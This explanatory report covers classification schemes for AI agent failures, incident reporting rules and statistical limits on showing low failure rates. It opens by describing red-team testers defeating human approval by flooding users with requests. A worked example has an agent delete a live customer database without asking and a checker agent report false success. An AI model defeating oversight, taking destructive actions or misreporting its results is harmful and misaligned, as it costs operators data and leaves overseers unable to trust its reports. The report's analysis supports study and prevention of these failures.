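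The testers succeeded most consistently at getting past human approval, for example by sending so many requests that the user stopped reading them. Microsoft describes this as happening at "very high frequency", but tests by determined attackers can't measure how often it happens in ordinary use, which is what matters to an operator. The method also affects which failures are listed. All seven additions concern attacks or information that helps attackers, and none covers an agent that makes a damaging mistake without an attacker's involvement.

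### MAST: categories from recorded failures

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, started from records of failures. They studied teams of language-model agents that divide a task, such as writing a program, among roles like planner, coder and reviewer. Annotators read traces, which are logs of everything the agents wrote and did, and grouped the problems they found instead of starting from fixed categories. The result is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which has 14 failure modes in three categories:

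- **System design:** for example, an agent ignores part of the task or repeats steps it has already finished.
- **Misalignment between agents:** for example, an agent does not ask about an unclear instruction, or ignores what another agent told it.
- **Task verification:** for example, the team stops too early, or checks its result badly or not at all.

The first version covered more than 200 tasks on seven software frameworks, and the final dataset has 1,642 traces. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares from an earlier version as 42% for the first category (design failures), 37% for the second and 21% for the third. These are percentages of the failures that annotators labeled, not of all runs.

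MAST classifies failures by mechanism, which helps developers because most modes suggest a fix. If agents often fail to ask about unclear instructions, for example, the developer can make them ask. But MAST mostly covers failures to do the task properly, and it doesn't rank them by harm, so a wrong puzzle solution counts the same as a deleted customer record.

The possible failure modes also depend on how developers build the team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (October 2026) covers agents that belong to different owners and keep their information private. Three MAST modes cannot arise in such teams, including the loss of a shared conversation history, which these agents do not have. Other failures are missing from MAST, such as an agent never discovering that another agent has a needed ability.

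### How consistently people apply the categories

Cemri and colleagues measured how well annotators agreed, using Cohen's kappa. This statistic corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The correction matters because most failure modes are absent from most traces, so two people who wrote "absent" every time would agree almost perfectly. Suppose two annotators each find a certain mode in 10 of 100 traces. If each had picked those 10 at random, they would still agree on 82% of the traces on average. If they actually agree on 96%, kappa is (0.96 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.78. In that case, they both flagged the same eight traces, and each flagged two that the other did not. They therefore disagree about four of the 12 traces that either of them flagged, even though a kappa of 0.78 sounds high.

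The human annotators reached strong agreement (0.88), but on only 15 traces. A failure mode that occurs in 5% of traces has a 46% chance of not appearing in a sample that small, so the score is weak evidence of agreement on rarer modes. Agreement was 0.79 on systems that the annotators had not used to develop the categories.

A language model labeled most of the 1,642 traces on its own. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.77, about the same as in the example above. Its mistakes are systematic, so adding more traces won't correct them. The dataset is therefore good evidence of which failure modes are common, but weaker evidence of each mode's exact share.

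Other users may also apply the labels differently. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies MAST to three cases in which teams of agents made poor forecasts. Two fit a MAST category, but the third, in which the agents drifted toward a compromise estimate, did not map cleanly to any single mode. The study places it closest to mode 2.4, which it describes as agents interpreting the same target differently. In MAST, however, mode 2.4 is information withholding, so combining the two sets of labels would count different failures under the same number.

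### Incident schemes and who was harmed

The AI Incident Database is a public collection, started in 2020, of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Most entries are based on news reports, and several articles about one event count as one incident. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology developed a scheme for classifying the harms in the database. To record a harm, an analyst must identify the harm, who or what suffered it, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behavior and the harm. The scheme separates tangible harms, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible ones, such as a violation of rights. It also separates harm that occurred from near misses.

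A second classification scheme for the database covers technical causes. Journalists rarely have access to a system's logs, so analysts mark each cause as known or possible. The database is therefore better evidence of who was hurt than of what caused the harm.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has tried to give governments a common vocabulary. Its *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not is an "AI hazard". Safety engineers would often call such an event a near miss instead.

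The OECD followed this in 2025 with *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*. It began with 88 possible items and cut them to 29, seven of them mandatory. The mandatory items include the type of harm, its severity, and how the AI system was connected to the harm. A form like this can record both cause and effect, so it is more useful for learning than a single category would be.

The European Union needs a definition that can trigger a legal duty. The AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. An incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes:

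- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The reporting duty was due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July. The European Commission published draft guidance on the duty in September 2025 and aims to align it with the OECD's framework.

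### One deleted database under three schemes

Suppose an online shop tells a team of agents to delete an old test database. The planning agent passes on the instruction as "remove the old customer database". Two databases fit that description, and the agent that carries out the deletion has access to both. It picks the live one without asking. A checking agent confirms that a database is gone and reports success. The shop restores its data from a backup but loses two days of orders.

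| Scheme | Likely classification | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (2025) | "Misinterpretation of instructions" (safety) or "excessive agency" (security) | Whether the analyst blames the agent's reading or its excessive freedom to act |
| MAST | Failure to ask for clarification, plus incomplete verification | Whether a checking agent exists and what it checks |
| EU AI Act | Not a serious incident, because a shop's database agent is not a high-risk system | Where the agent works and what the deletion leads to |

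The shop's case is a different kind of failure from the example of database deletion in Microsoft's list. In that example, the agent correctly identified the entries it was deleting and put its objective first, while the shop's agent made a mistake. Two careful analysts could therefore put the shop's case on opposite sides of Microsoft's main division. One would probably send it to a security team, which would restrict the agent's access, and the other to the developers, who would rewrite its instructions.

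MAST handles the case better because an analyst can give one trace several labels. The analyst can record both that the agent failed to ask a question and that the check was useless. Correcting either failure could have prevented the loss. However, MAST has no label for the agent's access to a database it never needed, which is perhaps the easiest problem to fix.

The EU classification does not depend on the mechanism, so the same error by the agents could be classified differently in another setting. If the agents dispatched ambulances, which the AI Act counts as a high-risk use, the same wrong choice could delay an ambulance and kill a patient, which would be a serious incident. If the deletion disrupted critical infrastructure, the class could depend on whether someone had kept a backup, because such a disruption must be irreversible to count as a serious incident.

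Classification schemes can reasonably differ, since a regulator and a programmer need different information. The overlap between categories in Microsoft's list is a bigger problem, because the total for each category depends on who sorted the failures.

### Why incident totals yield no rates

Khlaaf objects that efforts to list every harm from machine learning leave out how the harms apply to a specific system, how probable they are and how to find them. Aviation fills much of this gap by giving each severity class an allowable frequency, which the AI schemes do not do.

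Some of them rate severity. Siva Kumar and colleagues link their list to a "bug bar" that rates weaknesses as, for example, critical or important, so that response teams know what to fix first. The OECD's form also requires a severity rating. Under the AI Act, severity helps determine how quickly a provider must report an incident, within two to 15 days according to the law firm Jones Walker. It is not the only factor, because the Act allows ten days to report a death but two to report a serious disruption of infrastructure. These ratings all affect what people do after a failure, but they don't set a limit on how often the failure may occur.

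The schemes also don't count exposure, meaning how many times a system could have failed. The airlines' trade body can calculate an accident rate because it knows how many flights took place. Nobody publishes how many times agents worldwide have had the chance to delete a database. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* describes a catalog of 63 incidents from agents in commercial use, including runaway loops and exhausted budgets, but a failure rate can't be calculated from it without knowing how many runs the incidents came from.

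Without data on exposure, such as the number of agent runs, a trend in reported failures can be misleading. Suppose the press reports 10 wrong deletions in one year and 40 in the next, while the number of agent runs grows from one million to ten million. The reported rate has fallen from ten per million runs to four. If journalists covered one deletion in ten in the first year and one in two in the second, the true rate fell much further, from 100 per million runs to eight.

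Better reporting would help with part of this. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries and discusses near misses, mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. Near misses are more common than disasters, so patterns show up sooner, but calculating a rate from them still requires a denominator.

A company that runs agents could calculate a failure rate from its own logs. If its agents issue 200,000 deletion commands a year and four hit the wrong database, the rate is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per command. The company could then set limits by severity, such as one in 10,000 commands for mistaken deletions that a backup can reverse and one in ten million for those it can't. Four reversible mistakes would be well within the first limit. The second limit is much harder to check, because even if irreversible mistakes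 were happening at ten times the allowed rate, the company would have an 82% chance of seeing none in a year.

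## Can a very low failure rate be shown for a system that learned from data?

A company that goes a year without an irreversible mistake learns something about the true rate of such mistakes. Statisticians can calculate how much with a short formula, which also explains why testing alone can't confirm that a system meets aviation's strictest limits.

### How long a test has to last

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If this is below 5% for some value of *p*, a clean record would be surprising, so testers can rule that value out with 95% confidence. The highest value they can't rule out is the solution of:

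(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, *np* must be about 3, so the upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, for example, testers can claim that the system's failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

When the failure rate is per hour, the rule uses hours instead of trials. The table applies it to the FAA's limit for each severity class.

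| Severity class | Limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one unit | Time with 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 125 days | 3 hours |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

These are minimum times. A single failure during the test raises the last requirement from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion. A system also has to fail much less often than the limit allows to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour, it has only a 5% chance of running for 3 billion hours without a failure, compared with 74% if its rate is 10⁻¹⁰.

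In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA used calculations of this kind to argue that testing cannot establish the reliability that such software needs. If flight-control software processes ten inputs a second and must fail on no more than one ten-hour flight in a billion, it must fail on fewer than three inputs in 10¹⁵. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure of a system that just met this limit, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US has about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is lower.

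Computers have become so much cheaper since 1993 that a large company could now simulate three billion hours of driving, for example by running a million simulated cars in real time for 125 days. But the result applies to real roads only if each situation comes up as often in the simulation as it does there, including rare situations that nobody thought to program. The National Academies list the mismatch between simulated and real data among the main reasons learned systems perform worse after deployment.

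Finding and fixing faults doesn't shorten the test enough either. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give data from debugging a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the software less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the debugging records of six programs and estimated that removing enough bugs to reach the required failure rate would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

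A fix can also introduce a new and possibly worse fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain high confidence in a fix except by running the software for a long time afterwards. This is a particular problem for neural networks, because retraining a network on one kind of mistake can change its answers to unrelated inputs.

Butler and Finelli found one favorable case. A system that receives only one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second and testers could tell immediately whether the answer was right. An emergency shutdown system might receive inputs almost that rarely, but a car's camera produces many images every second.

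### What earlier evidence can add

The rule of three leaves out everything engineers knew before the test. In a Bayesian analysis, they express that knowledge as initial probabilities and update them with the test results. How much this helps depends on which initial probabilities they can justify.

Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a conventional program has no dangerous fault. If it has one, they expect it to cause one failure every 100,000 hours. The program then runs for a million hours without failing. A faulty program would have had about a 1 in 22,000 chance of doing so, so the run lowers the probability of a fault from 10% to about 1 in 200,000. The expected failure rate is then 5 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour, well below one in a billion.

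Now suppose the fault would cause a failure only once in ten million hours. A faulty program would have had a 90% chance of passing the same test, so passing lowers the engineers' estimate of the probability of a fault only from 10% to 9%. The expected failure rate is then 9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, nine times the limit. A million hours of testing can therefore rule out frequent failures, but a claim about rare ones still depends almost entirely on what the engineers believed before the test.

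Development assurance gives engineers some reason to believe that a conventional program has no dangerous fault, but they have no such reason for a network that interprets camera images. The National Academies conclude that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect. If that is right, evidence gathered before testing counts much like extra hours of testing. Engineers whose prior evidence is worth a million failure-free hours would still need 2,999 million more.

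The service record of a very similar system could provide evidence that strong, and Downer explains aviation's success this way. Relying on such a record is harder to justify for a network, because nobody can inspect two versions and confirm that they share the same rare failures. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining different kinds of evidence supports stronger claims about software, but not claims of ultra-high reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, while recognizing that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

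### From missed images to missed pedestrians

A learned component usually makes mistakes often enough for testers to measure its error rate. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) defines the component's failure probability as the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs it gets wrong.

Suppose a network misses pedestrians in 0.5% of clear images and 8% of foggy ones. Its overall miss rate is 0.65% in a city where 2% of images are foggy, but about three times as high, 2%, in a city where 20% are foggy.

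Missing a pedestrian in one image isn't necessarily dangerous, because the camera soon takes another. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian only if the network misses the pedestrian in five images in a row, and its average miss rate is 1%. If the misses are independent, the probability of five in a row is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. But whatever hid the pedestrian in one image, such as glare or an unusual coat, is probably still there in the next. If each miss makes the next one 90% likely, the probability is 0.01 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.7%.

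To get a rate per hour, engineers multiply this probability by how often the situation arises. If a car has to brake for a pedestrian once in 100 hours, independent misses would cause a collision once in a trillion hours, and correlated misses about once in 15,000 hours. Both networks miss 1% of images, so average accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two.

Each additional image lowers the probability of missing the pedestrian by a factor of 100 in the independent case, but only by a tenth in the correlated case. With correlated misses, the car would need about 176 images to reach 10⁻¹⁰, which takes more than 17 seconds at ten images a second. If one pedestrian in 1,000 is someone the network misses in every image, whatever the distance or angle, no number of images will be enough.

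### A worked example from an airport

Pai works through the whole calculation for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing airplane approaches an area it must not enter. A network looks for "No Entry" signs in images from a forward-facing camera. The system has time for 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six.

1. Pilots also watch for the signs, so Pai treats a missing warning as a minor failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour.
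2. A fault tree divides this allowance among the parts of the system. After adjustments for the length of a flight and the number of signs on the route, the camera and network may miss a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations, or one in 5,000.
3. The system misses a sign if the network fails on at least seven of the 12 images. For a per-image miss rate *p*, and assuming independent misses, the probability is the sum of C(12, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ for *i* from 7 to 12, where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. This equals 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 12.4%.
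4. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin. At that rate the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit.
5. Testers need enough images to be confident that the measured miss rate is close to the true one. For an error of at most 1.2 percentage points, with a 99.9% chance of being right, a standard formula requires 26,393 independent images.

A network that misses one image in ten can therefore be good enough, at least in theory. This result is useful because developers can measure a 10% miss rate but can't directly measure "minor". But the result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. The same formula implies that a network that misses 2% of images would miss fewer than one sign in a billion.

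Pai acknowledges that consecutive images are not independent. The method assumes independence only to set requirements, and testers must then check the system on realistic image sequences. Pai also argues that the requirements are a safe minimum, because random mistakes lie between the best case, in which the network is always right, and the worst, in which it is always wrong.

That argument does not make the 10% requirement safe on its own. Suppose a network recognizes nine out of ten signs in every image of them but never recognizes the tenth, perhaps because its paint has faded. The network fails on exactly 10% of images, which meets the requirement, but the system misses 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit.

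Testing whole approaches to a sign would expose the problem. By the rule of three, 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign would show that the system meets its limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. An airline or a group of airports could plausibly collect that many. The test would not be feasible if a missed sign were a catastrophic failure rather than a minor one. Pai defers false alarms to later work and concedes that the current requirements are too optimistic because they leave out false alarms.

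### Certifying a network by sampling

Mathematical proof would avoid the need for enormous tests. Researchers have proved safety properties of a small neural network for collision avoidance between aircraft. Levy and Perl (2026) say in *Bounding the Black Box* that this doesn't work for most commercial systems, because the proofs become impractical beyond a few thousand artificial neurons and require full access to the model's internals. A proof also needs a precise statement of what the network should do, and nobody knows how to define "there is a car in this image" in terms of pixels.

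Levy and Perl instead propose a two-stage statistical certification. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs for which it must hold. The authority has to do this openly, because how much risk to accept is a value judgment. The developer then uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to estimate an upper bound on the model's failure rate, and the model passes if the bound is no higher than the authority's limit.

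RoMA examines one input at a time:

1. It makes many slightly altered copies of an image, for example with added noise, and runs the network on each.
2. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer.
3. It tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, it applies a mathematical transformation and tests again.
4. It uses the fitted curve to calculate how often the score would be high enough to count as a failure.

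gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of images in one category, such as pedestrians, and averages the results. It then adds a margin for sampling error, using a formula known as Hoeffding's inequality.

Levy and Perl's case study is automatic emergency braking in a car. They adopt aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour and divide it among glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. They weight the failure probability for each source by how often that source occurs, and the weighted sum must not exceed 10⁻⁹. The developer then runs gRoMA on images of pedestrians. Levy and Perl call this a proof of concept and give no measured failure rate or sample size, so the study shows how certification would proceed but not that any braking system could pass.

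gRoMA also measures something different from the limit. The limit is per hour, while the tools estimate a probability per altered image, and Levy and Perl compare the two directly. At ten images a second, 10⁻⁹ per hour corresponds to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image if every missed image is dangerous. gRoMA also uses only images that the network originally classified correctly, so if the network misses 1% of pedestrians even without glare or noise, those pedestrians are left out of the estimate.

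The assumption that scores follow a normal distribution is the weakest part of RoMA at very low failure rates. Suppose RoMA tests 10,000 altered copies of an image and finds that the failure threshold lies six standard deviations above the average score. On a normal distribution, the probability of exceeding it is about 10⁻⁹, although no score in the sample came near it. Now suppose that one altered copy in 100,000 triggers a completely different response from the network. There is a 90% chance that none of the 10,000 copies does so. The scores would then still look normally distributed, but the true failure rate would be 10,000 times the calculated one. Levy and Perl warn that a narrow but catastrophic weakness could lead to an unsafe system being certified.

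RoMA's estimates have been close to exact results. On collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, they were within 1% of the true values and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. When researchers tested a language model on text with typing errors, the scores often failed the test for normality, but in a comparison with exact results RoMA's estimate was off by only 0.17 percentage points. That is accurate enough to tell a 94% success rate from a 90% one, but as a probability the error is 1.7 × 10⁻³, more than a million times the 10⁻⁹ limit in the braking study.

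Hoeffding's inequality doesn't depend on the bell curve, but it requires enormous samples. Levy and Perl point out that developers can use the inequality to calculate the sample size in advance. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, the formula Pai uses gives about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ images. A computer testing a million images a second would need 84,000 years. Counting failures directly still takes billions of images, but that is far fewer, because the rule of three works best when failures are rare.

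Statistical certification is more realistic when the permitted failure rate is higher. For a limit of one failure in 1,000, developers could test several thousand independent cases and count the failures, without assuming anything about the distribution of scores. The cases would still have to represent actual use. Levy and Perl say that a certificate becomes invalid if conditions differ materially from those of the test.

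### Limiting what the learned part can do

Engineers can also design the rest of the system so that a mistake by the learned component rarely causes harm. The airport system does this to some extent. Its failures are minor because pilots look for the signs themselves, so the network has to meet a limit of about one in 5,000 instead of one in a billion.

A common approach is to add a guard, a simple program that checks the learned component's commands and blocks dangerous ones. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this when engineers have only weak evidence about a component. Suppose a learned autopilot gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and a guard fails to block one dangerous command in 100,000. If the failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through once in 100 million hours. Testers could confirm the autopilot's rate in a few thousand hours. The guard is simple enough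 for engineers to specify completely and check with conventional methods.

Guards work best when engineers can describe safe operation with a few measurements. Nuclear plants, for example, have protection systems that act on pressure, temperature and flow without a detailed picture of the reactor core. An aircraft guard could limit how steeply an autopilot may pitch the nose down. Guarding against a missed pedestrian is much harder, because the guard would have to detect the pedestrian that the network missed. A radar could do this in some cases, but it would cause many false stops unless it could distinguish people from harmless objects.

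Another approach is to run several different versions of a component and let them vote. Butler and Finelli calculate that three versions, each running once a second and failing once in a million runs, would together fail about once in 100 million hours if their failures were independent. But they point out that testing can't establish this independence. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independent failures of two versions would coincide only about once in ten billion hours. Even if they actually coincided a thousand times as often, once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably not reveal it.

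Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program, written separately by different people, on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independent programs would have. This is another reason to back up a network with something that works differently, such as a rule-based system, instead of a second network.

A system can also monitor itself and switch to a safer mode in unfamiliar conditions, such as by slowing down in fog. The National Academies recommend that learned components report how uncertain they are, so that the system can act more cautiously when necessary. However, the monitor is often learned too. A network can recognize that an object is new only if it represents the features that make the object different, and it may never have learned to do so if those features didn't matter in training. The National Academies also find that developers cannot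 check before deployment whether their test examples represent the unfamiliar situations that a system will meet.

A fallback is also useful only if it can bring the system to a safe state. A car can usually slow down and stop, though not always safely on a motorway. An airplane cannot stop in flight, so its fallback must be able to fly it until it lands.

### Aviation guidance and the National Academies' findings

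Development assurance relies on written requirements. In a learned component, training examples largely replace those requirements, and the National Academies point out that these examples can never cover every possible input. Some safety standards forbid certain uses of machine learning.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them, and proposes linking numerical safety limits to the performance of learned models. According to Pai, it does not explain how to derive valid performance requirements from those limits, which measures to use or what values to accept.

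Two industry committees, SAE's G-34 and EUROCAE's WG-114, have been writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Regulators sit on both committees, which presented a joint example at an FAA meeting on AI safety in November 2024. The standard was still unpublished when Pai wrote in 2025. Pai expects aviation authorities to require both development assurance and numerical limits for learned components, a significant change from conventional aircraft software, which needs only development assurance. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that it was unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when the rest of a system had to meet them.

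The National Academies describe the gap between current performance and such limits as "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". They compare a 5% error rate, which is excellent on an image recognition benchmark, with failure rates below 10⁻⁹ for critical subsystems. The comparison is loose, since the benchmark counts mislabeled images and the limit applies to failures of a whole subsystem. As the airport example shows, a system can tolerate many image errors if they are spread out, so the gap is real mainly because these errors tend to occur close together.

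The National Academies recommend dividing a system's operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is meant to work, into scenarios, such as turning right across a crosswalk in the rain. Developers would then set an accuracy target for each scenario, instead of relying on a single average, and collect training data to meet each target. This would reveal poor results in rare conditions that an average can hide, and let developers set stricter targets where a mistake would do more harm.

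The amount of testing grows with the number of scenarios. If a car must handle 1,000 scenarios and may fail at most once in 10,000 encounters with each, the rule of three requires 30,000 failure-free trials per scenario, or 30 million in total. A large company could run that many with recorded and simulated data. But the National Academies also recommend that systems in changing environments keep collecting new examples and retraining. Retraining can change a network's behavior in any scenario, so a developer who updates the model every month would have to repeat all 30 million trials each time or find other evidence that the old results still apply.

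## What numerical limits are AI systems held to now?

No US regulator sets a maximum crash rate for driverless cars or a maximum probability of harm for general-purpose AI models. People judge driverless cars mainly by whether they crash less often than human drivers. For general-purpose models, companies and lawmakers describe the abilities and harms that worry them, usually without saying how unlikely a harm must be.

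### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

The largest comparison comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with police records for human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas. The baseline leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most. The comparison includes all crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

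| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals come from a standard formula for rare events and assume the human rate is known exactly, so they cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not errors in the baseline. For example, Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

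If Waymo's cars average 20 miles an hour, three serious crashes in 271 million miles is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, compared with 4 × 10⁻⁶ for human drivers. The FAA allows 10⁻⁷ per hour for each hazardous failure condition on an airliner. Waymo's rate is surprisingly close to that single-condition limit, given that it covers crashes from every cause, including other drivers' mistakes.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Reportable crashes were 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin,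 the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, although the sample was small.

In Waymo's own data on injury crashes, San Francisco has the largest reduction of any city, at 90%. IIHS's city figures may differ partly because they include crashes without injuries. A change in how analysts adjust the human baseline for location could also noticeably change a city's result, since Waymo's human injury rate for San Francisco is more than three times its rate for Phoenix.

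IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies do not have to disclose comparable mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies that report crashes to the federal government. This comparison can show that one type makes up an unusually large share of a company's crashes, but not whether the company crashes more often than people do.

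The average human driver is a lenient standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for a higher one, with safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". In some of its research, Waymo uses a simulated driver who is sober and watching the road. The company can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

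*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports insurance claims for Waymo's first 25.3 million miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for recent models. Recent models have better safety equipment, so equipment explains little of the gap.

### Harms that the comparison leaves out

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles.

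Waymo's crash reports include at least one death. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another vehicle, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Data* (2026). Even if that was the only death, human drivers at the national rate would have about a 20% chance of having at most one death over the same distance. Waymo would need about 435 million miles with only one death to show a lower death rate than human drivers with 95% confidence.

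The comparison also leaves out freeways. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after they repeatedly entered active construction zones, as Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports. Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over the problem. Its filing lists 11 incidents in closed lanes in about six weeks, none of which caused a collision or injury, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). A comparison of crash rates would not have shown this hazard even if it had covered freeways.

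### Is human performance the right standard?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) reject average human performance as a limit for AI. They write mainly about military uses of foundation models but cite similar objections in research on driverless cars.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that engineers should assess AI like any other safety-critical technology, rather than by comparing it with human workers. They say that doing a person's job is the system's purpose, whereas safety concerns the harm it causes while trying to achieve that purpose. They add that AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. The comparison with workers seems natural because AI developers hope to replace human labor. The engineers who set the first nuclear limits did not make it, because no worker could do a reactor's job.

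Misreading a row of cones in a construction zone is a systematic failure, so a whole fleet can make the same mistake. Human crash statistics don't reflect this risk.

On the other hand, a pedestrian who avoids injury benefits no matter how a human driver would have failed. Waymo says its comparison measures how its cars change the status quo, and that it uses other means, including a safety case, to decide whether a new version is safe enough. It also cites RAND Corporation modeling, which found that introducing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones.

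Traditional safety regulation sometimes compares a risk with that of the alternative, too. The 1986 nuclear goals compare the risk from reactors with that from other ways of generating electricity. A human baseline is therefore a reasonable test of whether driverless cars should replace drivers on certain roads. But it is a poor substitute for limits on particular failures, because the average can improve while one hazard gets worse. Waymo's injury crashes at intersections are 96% below the human rate, but its rear-end crashes are only 48% below.

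### Capability thresholds

General-purpose models have no such baseline, because nobody records how often people cause harm while doing the same mix of tasks. Developers instead use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards under a company's safety policy. One threshold might be the ability to substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. If tests show that a model has this ability, or cannot rule it out, the company adds protections such as filters on the model's answers and stronger defenses against its theft.

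A capability threshold does not limit the probability of harm. Suppose two models are equally good at breaking into computer systems, but one is available only to 200 vetted security teams and anyone can download the other. Both have crossed the same threshold, but the downloadable one is much more likely to help a criminal. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output. The scores leave out who might attack, which targets the attackers would choose and what would have to happen before anyone was hurt.

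The safeguards usually have no numerical limit either. A policy may require "strong" filters above a capability threshold without setting a limit on the remaining risk. Capability thresholds resemble aviation's development assurance levels in this respect.

Some laws set a precise threshold for the computing power used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes computing power as a common first way to identify models that need closer scrutiny. It is useful for this because developers can count the calculations before a model exists, but the count is only weak evidence of how dangerous the model is.

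### How much harm counts as catastrophic

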